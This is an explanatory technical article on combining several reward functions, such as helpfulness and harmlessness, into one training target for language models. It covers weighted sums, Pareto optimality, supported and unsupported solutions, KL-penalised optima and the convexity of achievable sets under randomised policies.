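# Combining several reward functions into one training target: weighted sums, ordered weighted averages, pessimism-optimism criteria, and the solutions each can reach

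## Several rewards, one number: the basic concepts

Scalarisation combines several measures of success into one number, so that an optimiser has a single quantity to maximise. It belongs to multi-objective optimisation, the branch of mathematics that deals with conflicting goals, such as raising a factory's profit and cutting its emissions. Developers of AI systems face the same problem when they train a model on several rewards at once, such as one score for how helpful a response is and another for how harmless it is. The rule that combines the scores is called a scalarising function. The choice of rule determines which trade-offs the optimiser can select, and under some rules it can never select a moderate compromise, whatever the settings.

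### Why training needs one number

A policy is the rule a system follows when it acts. A language model's policy is the probability it gives each possible response to a prompt. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. The model produces responses, something scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

The scores often come from a reward model, a learned function that rates a response. Developers usually train it on comparisons in which a person or another AI system picked the better of two responses. Paunova (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, writes out the standard recipe. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, training adjusts the reward model $R$ to make the following quantity small, on average over all the comparisons:

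$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other's. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change it. The zero point of such a reward model is therefore arbitrary, and a 4 from a helpfulness model may not be comparable with a 4 from a harmlessness model until both are on a common scale.

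Training then adjusts the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term is the KL penalty, which lowers the total as the policy moves away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages the policy from drifting towards strange text that the reward model overrates. Because of it, the policy with the highest total may earn less reward on every objective than a policy further from the reference would.

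In this formula $R$ is a single number, and the training step depends on that. For example, in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the model writes a group of responses to one prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Responses with a positive result become more likely, and those with a negative result become less likely. If a response is above average for helpfulness but below average for harmlessness, the first reward would make it more likely and the second less likely, and GRPO has no rule for resolving the conflict. According to *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the usual solution is to add up the rewards and run GRPO on the sum.

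With a single objective, one of any two policies is better or they tie. With several, one policy may beat another on one objective and lose on a second, so the policies are only partially ordered. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) point out that a scalarising function restores a complete ordering, but they are wary of fixing one in advance. In practice an engineer guesses at some penalties and bonuses, trains a policy, looks at its behaviour and guesses again, so most of the possible trade-offs are never examined. The engineer also ends up making decisions that belong to somebody else, such as how much flood risk a town should bear for the sake of irrigation. Hayes and colleagues give the example of controlling a wet clutch so that it engages quickly and smoothly. A first team used one hand-made reward and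 got acceptable results. A later team tried several scalarising functions and settings, and some of the resulting policies were better than the first team's.

Hayes and colleagues would often prefer to compute a set of policies and let the user choose among them afterwards. This postpones the choice of a trade-off but does not eliminate scalarising functions, because many algorithms that produce such sets solve a series of scalarised problems with different settings.

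### Where the rewards come from

The rewards usually measure different goals. Paunova's example is a customer service chatbot that has to be helpful, harmless, honest, concise and consistent with the company's tone. The rewards can also be mechanical. Liu and colleagues train models to call external software tools with one reward of 0 or 1 for correct formatting and another from −3 to 3 for calling the right tool with the right inputs. In their coding experiments, the rewards cover code accuracy, response length and bug rate.

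Such goals conflict in practice. In the experiments in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), the model trained only on the harmlessness reward scored highest on harmlessness, but its helpfulness dropped significantly. The data cannot determine how to weigh one goal against the other. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes such objectives as having "no natural scalarization".

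Developers still have to choose a way to combine the rewards. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that, for GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses to safety-related prompts for helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$, both between 0 and 1, and used the product $h \cdot s$ as the reward. A clearly unsafe response has $s = 0$, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A safe but useless response also gets a low reward. With a sum, a high helpfulness score could have made up for a severe safety violation.

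Several rewards can also be several estimates of one goal. A developer might train five reward models to score how helpful a response is, using different random starting points or different samples of the comparisons. The same formulas can combine these scores, but disagreement between them means something different. A response that scores 9 on one goal and 1 on another is lopsided, whereas scores of 9 and 1 from two estimates of the same goal suggest that at least one of the reward models is wrong. A developer who gives extra weight to the lowest estimate is guarding against that error, and there may be no trade-off to make.

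### Four policies, two scores

An objective vector is the list of scores, one per reward function, that a policy or a single response receives. A policy's scores are averages over prompts and its responses to them. The achievable set contains every objective vector that a permitted policy can produce.

Suppose a developer can choose among four policies, each scored from 0 to 10 on helpfulness and on harmlessness, where higher is better.

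| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 7 | 2 | 2 |

A policy is Pareto optimal if no achievable alternative is better on one objective and at least as good on all the others. All four policies are Pareto optimal. Policies A, D, C and B score 9, 7, 4 and 1 on helpfulness and 1, 2, 4 and 9 on harmlessness, so switching to a policy with a higher score on one objective always lowers the score on the other. The Pareto front is the set of objective vectors of all Pareto optimal policies, and here it contains all four policies' vectors.

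A policy is weakly Pareto optimal if no achievable alternative is strictly better on every objective. For example, a new policy E that scores (9, 0) is not Pareto optimal, because A is just as helpful and less harmful. But E is weakly Pareto optimal, because no policy scores above 9 for helpfulness. Nobody would choose E over A, but some scalarising functions cannot distinguish Pareto optimal policies from those that are only weakly Pareto optimal.

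The ideal point is the vector of the best values attainable on each objective separately. For the four policies it is (9, 9), with the first number from A and the second from B. No policy achieves it, as is usual when objectives conflict.

A compromise solution is a Pareto optimal point with no very low score on any objective. The threshold for "very low" is a matter of judgement, but any cut-off between 2 and 4 makes C the only compromise solution. D has two points less helpfulness than A and one point more harmlessness, so it is less lopsided than A but still lopsided. Somebody might reasonably want that trade-off, and a method that can select C may fail to select D.

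The ranking depends on the rule for combining the two scores. Adding them puts A and B first with 10 each and C last with 8. Multiplying them puts C first with 16, ahead of D with 14, while A and B get 9 each.

### Supported and unsupported points

The most common scalarising function is the linear weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a fixed weight for that objective and adds the results. A Pareto optimal point is supported if it maximises some weighted sum with non-negative weights, at least one of them positive, and unsupported if it maximises none. A and B are supported, but C and D are unsupported because A or B has a higher total whatever the weights.

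Bachtler (2026) warns in *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* that definitions of "supported" differ between publications. The main disagreement is over whether weights can be zero. In *On Supportedness in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization*, Könen and Stiglmayr (2025) reserve the word for points that are optimal under strictly positive weights, and call the wider class, which also allows zero weights, "weakly supported". They give an example with three costs to minimise and four solutions: (2, 9, 1), (3, 6, 1), (8, 3, 1) and (6, 5, 1). The last is optimal only if all the weight goes on the third cost, when all four tie. They prove that the two definitions pick out the same points when there are two objectives and solutions are whole numbers. The same argument covers any finite list of policies scored on two rewards, so A, B, C and D have the same status under both definitions.

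Whether a point is supported depends on what else is achievable, not on whether it is a compromise. D is unsupported, yet it is lopsided. If the developer found a policy scoring (6, 6), it would be a compromise and also supported, because it would beat C on both scores and win under equal weights with a total of 12.

It is harder to say how much a developer loses by missing the unsupported points. Könen and Stiglmayr note that in combinatorial problems, such as choosing which items to pack into a knapsack, unsupported points typically outnumber supported ones, and some may be reasonable compromises. They also cite a computational study of knapsack and assignment problems in which the supported points alone represented the whole front well. Neither finding transfers directly to language models, whose possible policies are numerous and vary continuously.

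### Three questions to ask of a scalarising function

Emmerich and Deutz (2018), in *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization*, recommend checking whether the optima of any scalarising function are always Pareto optimal, and whether changing the function's settings can produce every Pareto optimal point. For a trained model, it also matters how training searches for those optima.

1. Is each of the function's optima Pareto optimal?
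2. Can each Pareto optimal point be made an optimum by some setting of the function?
3. Does training find that optimum?

The answers are independent of one another. A weighted sum with strictly positive weights has only Pareto optimal optima, but no choice of weights selects C. The Chebyshev method minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from the ideal point. Emmerich and Deutz show that suitable weights can make any Pareto optimal point its optimum, but its optima can also be points that are only weakly Pareto optimal.

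Könen and Stiglmayr state that the optimum of a weighted sum is guaranteed to be Pareto optimal if every weight is strictly positive, but only weakly Pareto optimal if some weights are zero. For example, with all the weight on helpfulness, A and E tie at 9, and an optimiser may return E, which is only weakly Pareto optimal. Emmerich and Deutz's claim is therefore slightly too strong, since they state that the optimum lies on the Pareto front for any non-negative weights, so long as one is positive.

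Ties complicate the second question too. Suppose C scored (5, 5) instead of (4, 4). Under equal weights, A, B and C would all total 10, so C would count as supported. But no other weights would make C optimal, and even with equal weights the optimiser could return A or B instead. A developer who wants a particular compromise therefore needs a setting that makes it the only optimum, not just one of several.

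In *ParetoChat*, a study of conventional optimisation software, Ceyhan (2026) notes that the outcomes a user can get depend on both the available scalarising functions and how well the solver optimises each of them. Statements that a function can represent the whole front assume exact optimisation, but nobody optimises a neural network exactly. Liu and colleagues found that when one reward is much easier to earn than the others, a model often concentrates on it regardless of the weights, and even a large change in the weights may not correct this. This observation alone does not show whether the search missed the optimum of the weighted sum or the optimum itself favoured the easy reward.

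### Three meanings of "non-convex"

Discussions of why weighted sums fail often blame "non-convexity", a word that covers three separate conditions with different remedies.

One is a dent in the achievable set. Suppose we add to the achievable set every vector that some achievable vector equals or beats on all objectives. The set is dented if this filled-in region is not convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points leaves the region somewhere. The midpoint between A and B is (5, 5), and no policy scores at least 5 on both rewards, so the example has a dent, and C and D lie in it. (This assumes that only the four policies are permitted; a policy that chose between A and B by coin flip would average exactly (5, 5).) Neussel and Stein (2025), in *On Supportedness-Promoting Image Space Transformations in Multiobjective Optimization*, call problems without a dent "convexlike",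 and in these every Pareto optimal point is supported. Emmerich and Deutz, who minimise costs, call a front without a dent "convex", but their definitions make the same front "concave" when the costs are turned into rewards.

A different condition is that the scalarising function itself is not concave. A function is concave if its value at the midpoint of any two inputs is never below the average of its values at those inputs. A weighted sum is always concave, even when the set is dented. OpenAI's product of helpfulness and safety is not concave, because it is 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1) but only 0.25 halfway between, which is below the average of 0.5. This is fairly harmless, since for positive scores the product ranks vectors exactly as the sum of their logarithms does, and that sum is concave. A function that returned the better of the two scores would be more troublesome. Along the straight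 line from A to B it falls from 9 to 5 and rises back to 9, so an optimiser that only moves uphill finishes at whichever end it started nearer.

The remaining condition concerns the network. A language model's policy depends on billions of parameters in a complicated way, so the expected reward is not a concave function of those parameters, even with a single reward and no scalarising function. Training moves the parameters in small uphill steps and can stop at a local optimum, where no small step helps although better policies exist further away. Guarantees for training methods are therefore modest. He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, prove that their method converges to a "Pareto stationary point", which they describe as one where no objective can improve without another getting worse. That description holds only for small steps. Stationarity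 means that some non-negative weighting of the objectives' slopes adds up to zero, which is true at every local optimum but can also be true at other points. Neussel and Stein similarly warn that, with weighted sums, a solution that is optimal only among its neighbours need not be Pareto optimal overall.

A developer who tries a range of weights and gets only lopsided models cannot tell from the results alone whether training is stuck in local optima or the achievable set has a dent. New random starting points or a better optimiser may help with local optima, but not with a dent. With the four policies of the example, a perfect optimiser would return A or B under every weighting, so a run that returned C would have failed to maximise its objective.

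## Linear weighted sums

### The formula and its geometry

The linear weighted sum turns an objective vector $v = (v_1, \dots, v_m)$ into the number

$$f_w(v) = w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_m v_m.$$

The weights are non-negative and usually add up to 1. With two rewards, a single number $w$ sets both weights, $w$ for the first reward and $1-w$ for the second. Ceyhan traces the method to a 1963 paper by Zadeh.

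Each policy is a point on a chart with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical axis. Points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line of slope $-w/(1-w)$, and a higher sum means a parallel line further up and to the right. The optima are the point or points where the furthest of these lines that still touches the achievable set meets it. The same holds for three rewards, with planes in place of lines.

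The weights set only the slope of the line. For the four policies, a line with equal weights touches both A at (9, 1) and B at (1, 9), and C and D lie below it. A steeper line (more weight on helpfulness) touches only A, and a shallower one touches only B.

The guarantee of Pareto optimality takes a few lines to prove. Suppose every weight is positive and $v$ has the highest weighted sum. If $v$ were not Pareto optimal, some achievable $v'$ would be better on one objective and at least as good on the others. The difference between the two sums is

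$$f_w(v') - f_w(v) = \sum_i w_i\,(v'_i - v_i).$$

No term is negative and at least one is positive, so $v'$ has the higher sum, which contradicts the choice of $v$.

If some weights are zero, the argument fails, because $v'$ may be better only on an objective with zero weight, and then the two sums are equal. The optimum is still at least weakly Pareto optimal, because a $v'$ that was strictly better on every objective would also be better on one with positive weight, so its sum would be higher. If the optimum is unique, it is fully Pareto optimal, since, as *SURFACE* (2026) points out, a dominating point would have an equal or higher sum.

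### Why C and D never win

With weight $w$ on helpfulness, the four policies have these weighted sums:

| Policy | Scores | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 1) | $1 + 8w$ |
| B | (1, 9) | $9 - 8w$ |
| C | (4, 4) | $4$ |
| D | (7, 2) | $2 + 5w$ |

The weighted sums for A and B add up to 10 for any $w$, so the larger of the two is always at least 5. C's weighted sum is always 4, so no choice of $w$ makes C the best option.

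D never has the highest weighted sum. When $w$ is at most 0.5, D scores at most 4.5 and B scores at least 5. When $w$ is above 0.5, A beats D by $3w - 1$, which is more than 0.5. D comes closest at equal weights, where it loses by half a point.

No weights select C or D, because each is beaten on both rewards by a mixture of A and B. A mixture of 80% A and 20% B averages (7.4, 2.6), so its weighted sum is higher than D's under any weights. The mixture's sum is an average of the sums for A and B, so at least one of those must be as high as the mixture's and therefore higher than D's. An even mixture, which averages (5, 5), rules out C in the same way. The converse also holds, so a Pareto optimal point is unsupported exactly when some mixture of achievable points beats it on every objective. The mixture need not be a real option, although it becomes one if the developer permits randomised policies.

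Ceyhan describes supported points as lying on the boundary of the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains the achievable set. Supported points lie only on the part of that boundary that an outward-moving line can touch last. C is also on the boundary of the hull of the four points, but it is on the side facing the origin, so it is not supported.

The usual reference for this failure is *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997), which explains geometrically why the method can reach every part of the front only if the front has no dent. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (Lin, Zhen and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this on a synthetic problem with a dented front, where none of 100 runs with random weights reached the dented part. The problem also occurs when a developer chooses from a finite list. *CRAFT* (2026) describes a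 search for prompts that are both accurate and short, and it avoids ranking candidate prompts by a weighted sum because of such dents.

For the developer with four policies, the selected policy changes abruptly as the weight varies. Every $w$ below 0.5 returns B, with a helpfulness of 1, and every $w$ above 0.5 returns A, with a helpfulness of 9. Moving the weight in smaller steps doesn't help, because no weight selects a policy between them.

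### What a weight means

Hayes and colleagues define an objective's weight as the amount that one unit of that objective contributes to the total, so the ratio of two weights is an exchange rate. With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, one point of helpfulness adds as much to the total as 2.33 points of harmlessness. These weights don't mean that helpfulness is 70% of what matters.

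The effect of a weight depends on the scale of its reward. Suppose the developer starts to score helpfulness from 0 to 100 and changes nothing else. A is now (90, 1) and B is (10, 9). Under equal weights they used to tie, but now A gets 45.5 and B gets 9.5. The choice used to switch from B to A at $w = 0.5$ and now switches at $w = 1/11$, or about 0.09. To restore the old behaviour, the developer has to divide helpfulness's weight by 10 relative to the other weight. Adding a constant to a reward, by contrast, changes every policy's total equally and doesn't affect the choice.

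Reward functions usually have different scales. In Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiments, the correctness reward could change an equally weighted sum by up to six points, while the formatting reward could change it by only one.

With learned reward models the mismatch is harder to see. Under the standard recipe, a reward model that fits its data well gives two responses a score difference $d$ such that $\sigma(d)$ equals the share of raters who prefer the first. If 90% of raters agree, $d$ is about 2.2, but if only 60% agree, it is about 0.4. A goal on which raters tend to agree therefore gets larger score differences, and more influence over an equally weighted sum, than a goal on which they are divided, even if it is no more important. Normalising the rewards separately puts them on a common scale, but choosing that scale is then part of choosing the weights.

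Outcomes do not change in proportion to weights. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a designer who wants to double a power plant's average output. Doubling the weight on output may not achieve this, because the outcome also depends on which policies are achievable. In the four-policy example, raising $w$ from 0.1 to 0.4 has no effect, whereas raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 multiplies helpfulness by nine.

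### Evenly spaced weights, unevenly spaced solutions

A developer who is unsure of the right trade-off can train one policy for each of several weightings. Felten, Talbi and Danoy (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition*, describe each set of weights as aimed at a particular region of the front. But choosing the weights is a poor way to control which region a policy reaches, even when the front has no dent. Das and Dennis traced this drawback to the relationship between the weights and the slope of the front.

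Consider a front on which the second score is $v_2 = 1 - v_1^3$, with $v_1$ between 0 and 1. It bulges outward everywhere, so every point on it is supported. With weight $w$ on the first reward, the optimum maximises

$$w v_1 + (1-w)(1 - v_1^3).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $3v_1^2 = w/(1-w)$, and therefore

$$v_1 = \sqrt{\frac{w}{3(1-w)}},$$

as long as this is no more than 1. Beyond that, the optimum stays at the end of the front.

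| $w$ | $v_1$ | $v_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Five evenly spaced weights give only four different solutions, with a wide gap between (0.58, 0.81) and (1, 0). Each weight selects the point where the front has a particular slope, and the front's steepness is $3v_1^2$. Where the slope changes slowly, a small change in the weight moves the optimum a long way. The steepness reaches only 3 at the corner (1, 0), so every weight from 0.75 upward, which means an exchange rate of 3 to 1 or more, selects that corner. The developer can reach any solution in the gap by finding the right weight. For instance, $v_1 = 0.8$ requires a weight of about 0.66.

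*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) addresses this problem by adjusting the weights, since equal changes in weight can move the solution unequal distances along the front. The method trains policies at evenly spaced weights, measures the distances between neighbouring objective vectors, and estimates how far along the front each weight's solution lies. It then picks new weights whose solutions should be equally spaced, and repeats the process several times. On Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test problem that trades treasure value against travel time, the widest gap between neighbouring solutions was 17 times the narrowest with evenly spaced weights and 1.45 times with the adjusted weights. The unevenness varies a lot between tasks. On one that trades fishing against collecting wood, evenly spaced weights gave a ratio of 1.75, which the method cut to 1.12.

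They also fine-tuned a half-billion-parameter language model to summarise Reddit posts, using one reward model for quality and another for factual faithfulness. With the same amount of training, the ratio fell from 5.9 to 2.9. The ratio is noisy, with a standard deviation of more than 5 for their method, because each estimate used only 64 prompts. A steadier measure, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, fell from 0.65 to 0.30.

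Any such scheme measures "equal distance" in the units of the rewards, so rescaling one reward changes which solutions count as evenly spread. Better spacing also cannot make a weighted sum reach an unsupported point. For dented fronts, Jiang and colleagues switch to a Chebyshev function.

### Why it remains the default

Weighted sums remain popular despite these drawbacks. According to *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023), they have been the default since the field began in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning with several objectives, reports that most methods in its area still use them because they are simple.

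A weighted sum of rewards is itself an ordinary reward, so a developer can use it with any training algorithm without changing the algorithm. Adding up the weighted sums from each step also gives the weighted sum of the total rewards. Suppose an agent earns (4, 0) in one step and (0, 4) in the next. With weights of one half each, each step is worth 2, and their total of 4 equals the weighted sum of the overall result, (4, 4). If the score is instead the worse of the two rewards, each step is worth 0, so the per-step scores add up to 0 even though the overall result is worth 4.

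Weighted sums are compatible with the Bellman equation, which many reinforcement learning algorithms rely on. The equation expresses the value of a situation as the next reward plus the value of the situation that follows. With a weighted sum, the rewards an agent has already earned add a fixed amount to its total, so they don't affect what it should do next. They do under the worse-of-two rule, which counts only the lower of the two totals, because an agent that has collected (4, 0) should now pursue the second reward and one that has collected (0, 4) should pursue the first. Hayes and colleagues show that the Bellman equation fails for non-linear functions applied to the total return. This advantage of weighted sums is smaller for a language model that gets one score per finished response than for an agent that collects rewards over many steps.

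The weighted sum of a policy's average scores equals the average of the weighted sums for its individual responses, so a developer can score each response separately and still optimise the policy's overall result.

A weighted sum is also sometimes the right function. Hayes and colleagues give the example of objectives that are quantities of goods to buy or sell on an open market, where the weights are the market prices. A weighted sum is doubtful when the exchange rate between objectives should depend on how much of each we already have. Under fixed weights, a fall in harmlessness from 9 to 8 lowers the total by the same amount as a fall from 1 to 0, and enough helpfulness can make up for either. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) argues that weighted sums assume values can always compensate for one another, which is wrong for high-stakes priorities. This objection is separate from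 the one about dents, and it would apply even if every point on the front were supported, because the developer would still have to find weights that happened to lead to an acceptable policy.

Fixed weights put Pareto optimal points out of reach only if the achievable set has a dent. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) argues that fixed weights cannot find the best trade-offs for language models because the mapping from a network's parameters to its scores is non-convex, but a non-convex mapping doesn't imply a dent. The paper's methods, which change the weights during training, reached better trade-offs than fixed weights in fewer steps. That is evidence about how well training finds good trade-offs, but it doesn't show whether a perfect optimiser would have had any difficulty with fixed weights.

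### The optimum under a KL penalty

When training includes a KL penalty, the optimum of a weighted sum has an exact formula. For a prompt $x$, write $R_w(x,y) = \sum_i w_i R_i(x,y)$ for the weighted reward of a response $y$. The policy that maximises average weighted reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence is

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R_w(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},$$

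where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take the logarithm of the formula, solve for $R_w$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_w).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi_w$, so $\pi_w$ is the unique optimum.

Suppose a model has four possible responses to a prompt, with the same scores as policies A to D, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 25%. Under equal weights and $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives A and B 34% each, D 20% and C 12%. With $\beta = 0.1$, A and B get almost 50% each and C gets close to 0%. The penalty makes the probabilities shift gradually as the weight changes, instead of jumping from B to A. However, C is never the most likely response, because under any weighting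 training multiplies the probability of A or of B by a larger factor than that of C.

Only the ratios $w_i/\beta$ matter in this formula, so doubling all the weights has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Without a penalty, the overall size of the weights is irrelevant, but with one, adding a third reward without changing the first two weights also weakens the penalty relative to the total reward.

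### The cost of fixing one weighting

A model is trained with one set of weights, but its users may later want another. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) calls the resulting loss a "capability tax". It compares a model trained with weights $w$ to an idealised alternative, which keeps the reference model and picks, from all the responses that model could give, the best one under the weights $w'$ that the user turns out to want. If there are finitely many responses, with one best response under $w$ and a different one under $w'$, then for small enough $\beta$ the trained model's average score under $w'$ is strictly lower than the alternative's.

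The proof follows from the closed form. As $\beta$ shrinks, the probability of every response except the best one under $w$ becomes negligible, so the model gives that response nearly every time, regardless of its value under $w'$.

For example, suppose the developer trains with a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness, which makes A the best of the four responses, and a user later wants a weight of 0.4, which makes B the best. Each scores 5.8 under its own weight.

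| Training | Average score at weight 0.6 | Average score at weight 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 4.75 | 4.50 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 5.26 | 4.31 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 5.80 | 4.20 |

Stronger optimisation closes the gap for the weighting used in training and widens it for the other, where the loss approaches 1.6 points.

A gap does not by itself show that the training weights differ from the user's. Even the untrained model falls short of 5.8, because it sometimes gives a worse response, while the idealised alternative never does. A gap also remains at any positive $\beta$, even when the user wants exactly the weights used in training. With mismatched weights, however, the gap no longer shrinks to zero as $\beta$ does. The same result applies beyond linear sums, since a model trained hard on any single fixed score will concentrate on the responses that are best under it.

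Gans accepts that training a weighting into the model is often worthwhile, since it raises the average score if the objective is stable and the reward model is accurate. Choosing among many responses at the time of use takes computing power and delays the answer, and it works only if the reference model produces good candidates often enough. If B came up once in a million attempts, a sample of 100 responses would almost never include it. Where such selection is impractical and the objective may change, Gans suggests a larger $\beta$, which limits the loss under other weightings but lowers the score under the chosen one.

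## Randomised policies and the shape of the achievable set

The dent in the four-policy example disappears if the developer permits randomised policies, because the mixtures of A and B that beat C and D become available. C and D are then no longer Pareto optimal, so the developer loses nothing by using a method that can't select them. The new Pareto front is the straight line from A to B, and every point on it is supported because its two scores add up to 10.

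Whether weighted sums miss anything therefore depends on which policies the developer permits.

### Why mixing fills every dent

Suppose a policy $\pi$ gives response $y$ to a prompt with probability $\pi(y)$. Its average score on objective $i$ is

$$v_i(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,R_i(y).$$

The formula multiplies each probability by a fixed number and adds the results, so the score is linear in the probabilities. If a developer follows $\pi$ with probability $\lambda$ and another policy $\pi'$ otherwise, the mixture's objective vector is $\lambda v(\pi) + (1-\lambda) v(\pi')$. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, this vector moves along the line segment between $v(\pi')$ and $v(\pi)$. The achievable set then contains the segment between any two of its points, so it is convex.

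*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) works out which policies a developer has to compute to offer users a choice of trade-offs. A convex coverage set includes an optimal policy for every choice of linear weights. In the four-policy example, A and B are enough. A Pareto coverage set includes, for every possible policy, one that equals or dominates it. If the developer permits only the four policies, a Pareto coverage set must include all of them.

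| How users rank policies | Deterministic policies only | Randomised policies permitted |
|---|---|---|
| By a weighted sum | Convex coverage set | Convex coverage set |
| By some other increasing function | Pareto coverage set | Convex coverage set, plus mixing |

Only one of the four cases requires a Pareto coverage set, although Pareto optimality is the usual standard in the field, because mixtures of policies in the convex coverage set match or beat every other policy. If some policy lay beyond all of those mixtures, some choice of weights would rank it above every policy in the set. This is impossible because the set includes an optimum for every choice of weights. The policies in the set can all be deterministic, because a weighted sum of rewards is itself a single reward, and a single reward always has a deterministic optimum.

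The developer does have to choose carefully which policies to mix. If another policy scored (6, 6), an even mixture of A and B would be worse than that policy. The useful mixtures would combine the new policy with either A or B. Roijers and colleagues therefore advise mixing only policies that are neighbours on the front.

Alternating between actions can have the same effect as choosing between them at random. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example by White in which an agent repeatedly chooses among three actions, worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Among policies that always repeat one action, all three are Pareto optimal. But an agent that alternates between the first two actions does better on both objectives than one that repeats the third, provided that each step counts for more than half as much as the step before it.

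### Decisions in several steps

An agent that acts over several steps can toss a coin at the start to choose a policy and follow it to the end, and its scores then average as above. A stationary policy instead randomises at every step, with probabilities that depend only on the current situation. Modern reinforcement learning usually looks for stationary policies. According to Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, researchers had believed for more than a decade that these policies produce non-convex achievable sets, and this was the main reason for thinking that weighted sums could not find every Pareto optimal policy. Lu and colleagues proved that the achievable set for stationary policies is convex.

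The result isn't obvious, because averaging two policies' action probabilities doesn't average their scores. Suppose an assistant receives a doubtful request. It can refuse, which scores (1, 9), or ask a follow-up question. After the question it can help in full, which scores (9, 1), or give up, which scores (0, 0). One policy always asks and then helps. Another always refuses, but would give up if it had asked. Averaging their probabilities in each situation produces an assistant that refuses half the time, helps a quarter of the time and gives up a quarter of the time. It scores (2.75, 4.75), whereas the average of the two policies' scores is (5, 5).

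The solution is to average how often each action happens. An occupancy measure records this for every action in every situation.

| Situation and action | Ask, then help | Refuse | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the request: ask | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| At the request: refuse | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After asking: help | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After asking: give up | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The assistant in the last column asks half the time and always helps after asking. This policy is stationary and scores (5, 5).

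Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sets out the general argument for an agent that values each step $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, with $\gamma$ below 1. The occupancy measure of action $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$\mu(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

Every score is linear in these numbers, since $v_i = \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, r_i(s,a)$, where $r_i(s,a)$ is the expected reward for taking the action there. The numbers also have to obey a balance rule. The time an agent spends in a situation $s'$ must equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted flow from elsewhere:

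$$\sum_a \mu(s',a) = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\mu(s,a).$$

Here $p_0$ gives the starting probabilities and $P$ the probabilities of moving between situations. Any non-negative numbers that satisfy this rule are the occupancy measure of some stationary policy, which chooses action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability $\mu(s,a) / \sum_b \mu(s,b)$. The rule consists of linear equations, so the average of two solutions is also a solution. Averaging two policies' occupancy measures therefore gives the occupancy measure of a third policy, whose scores are the averages of theirs.

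Lu and colleagues also give a proof that doesn't rely on occupancy measures. If a policy is not optimal under any weights, positive or negative, small changes to its probabilities in several situations at once can move its objective vector in any direction. A series of these changes can therefore move the vector along the straight line between the objective vectors of two such policies.

The occupancy argument assumes that every reward comes from the same environment. This would fail if, for example, a developer measured helpfulness with real users and harmlessness with simulated users who react differently. Grand-Clément gives an example with two environments in which the same two actions have swapped effects. The scores of stationary policies there form a curve that bulges outwards, which isn't a convex set, and stationary policies no longer suffice. A policy that tosses a fair coin at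 every step scores about (0.67, 2.67). A policy that tosses a coin once, then switches to the other action if the first left it where it started, scores (0.75, 3).

### Corners, faces and deterministic policies

In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that when a problem has a finite number of situations, actions and steps, the set achievable with randomised policies is a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners, such as a polygon. Deterministic policies achieve the corners, and mixtures of those policies achieve the remaining points.

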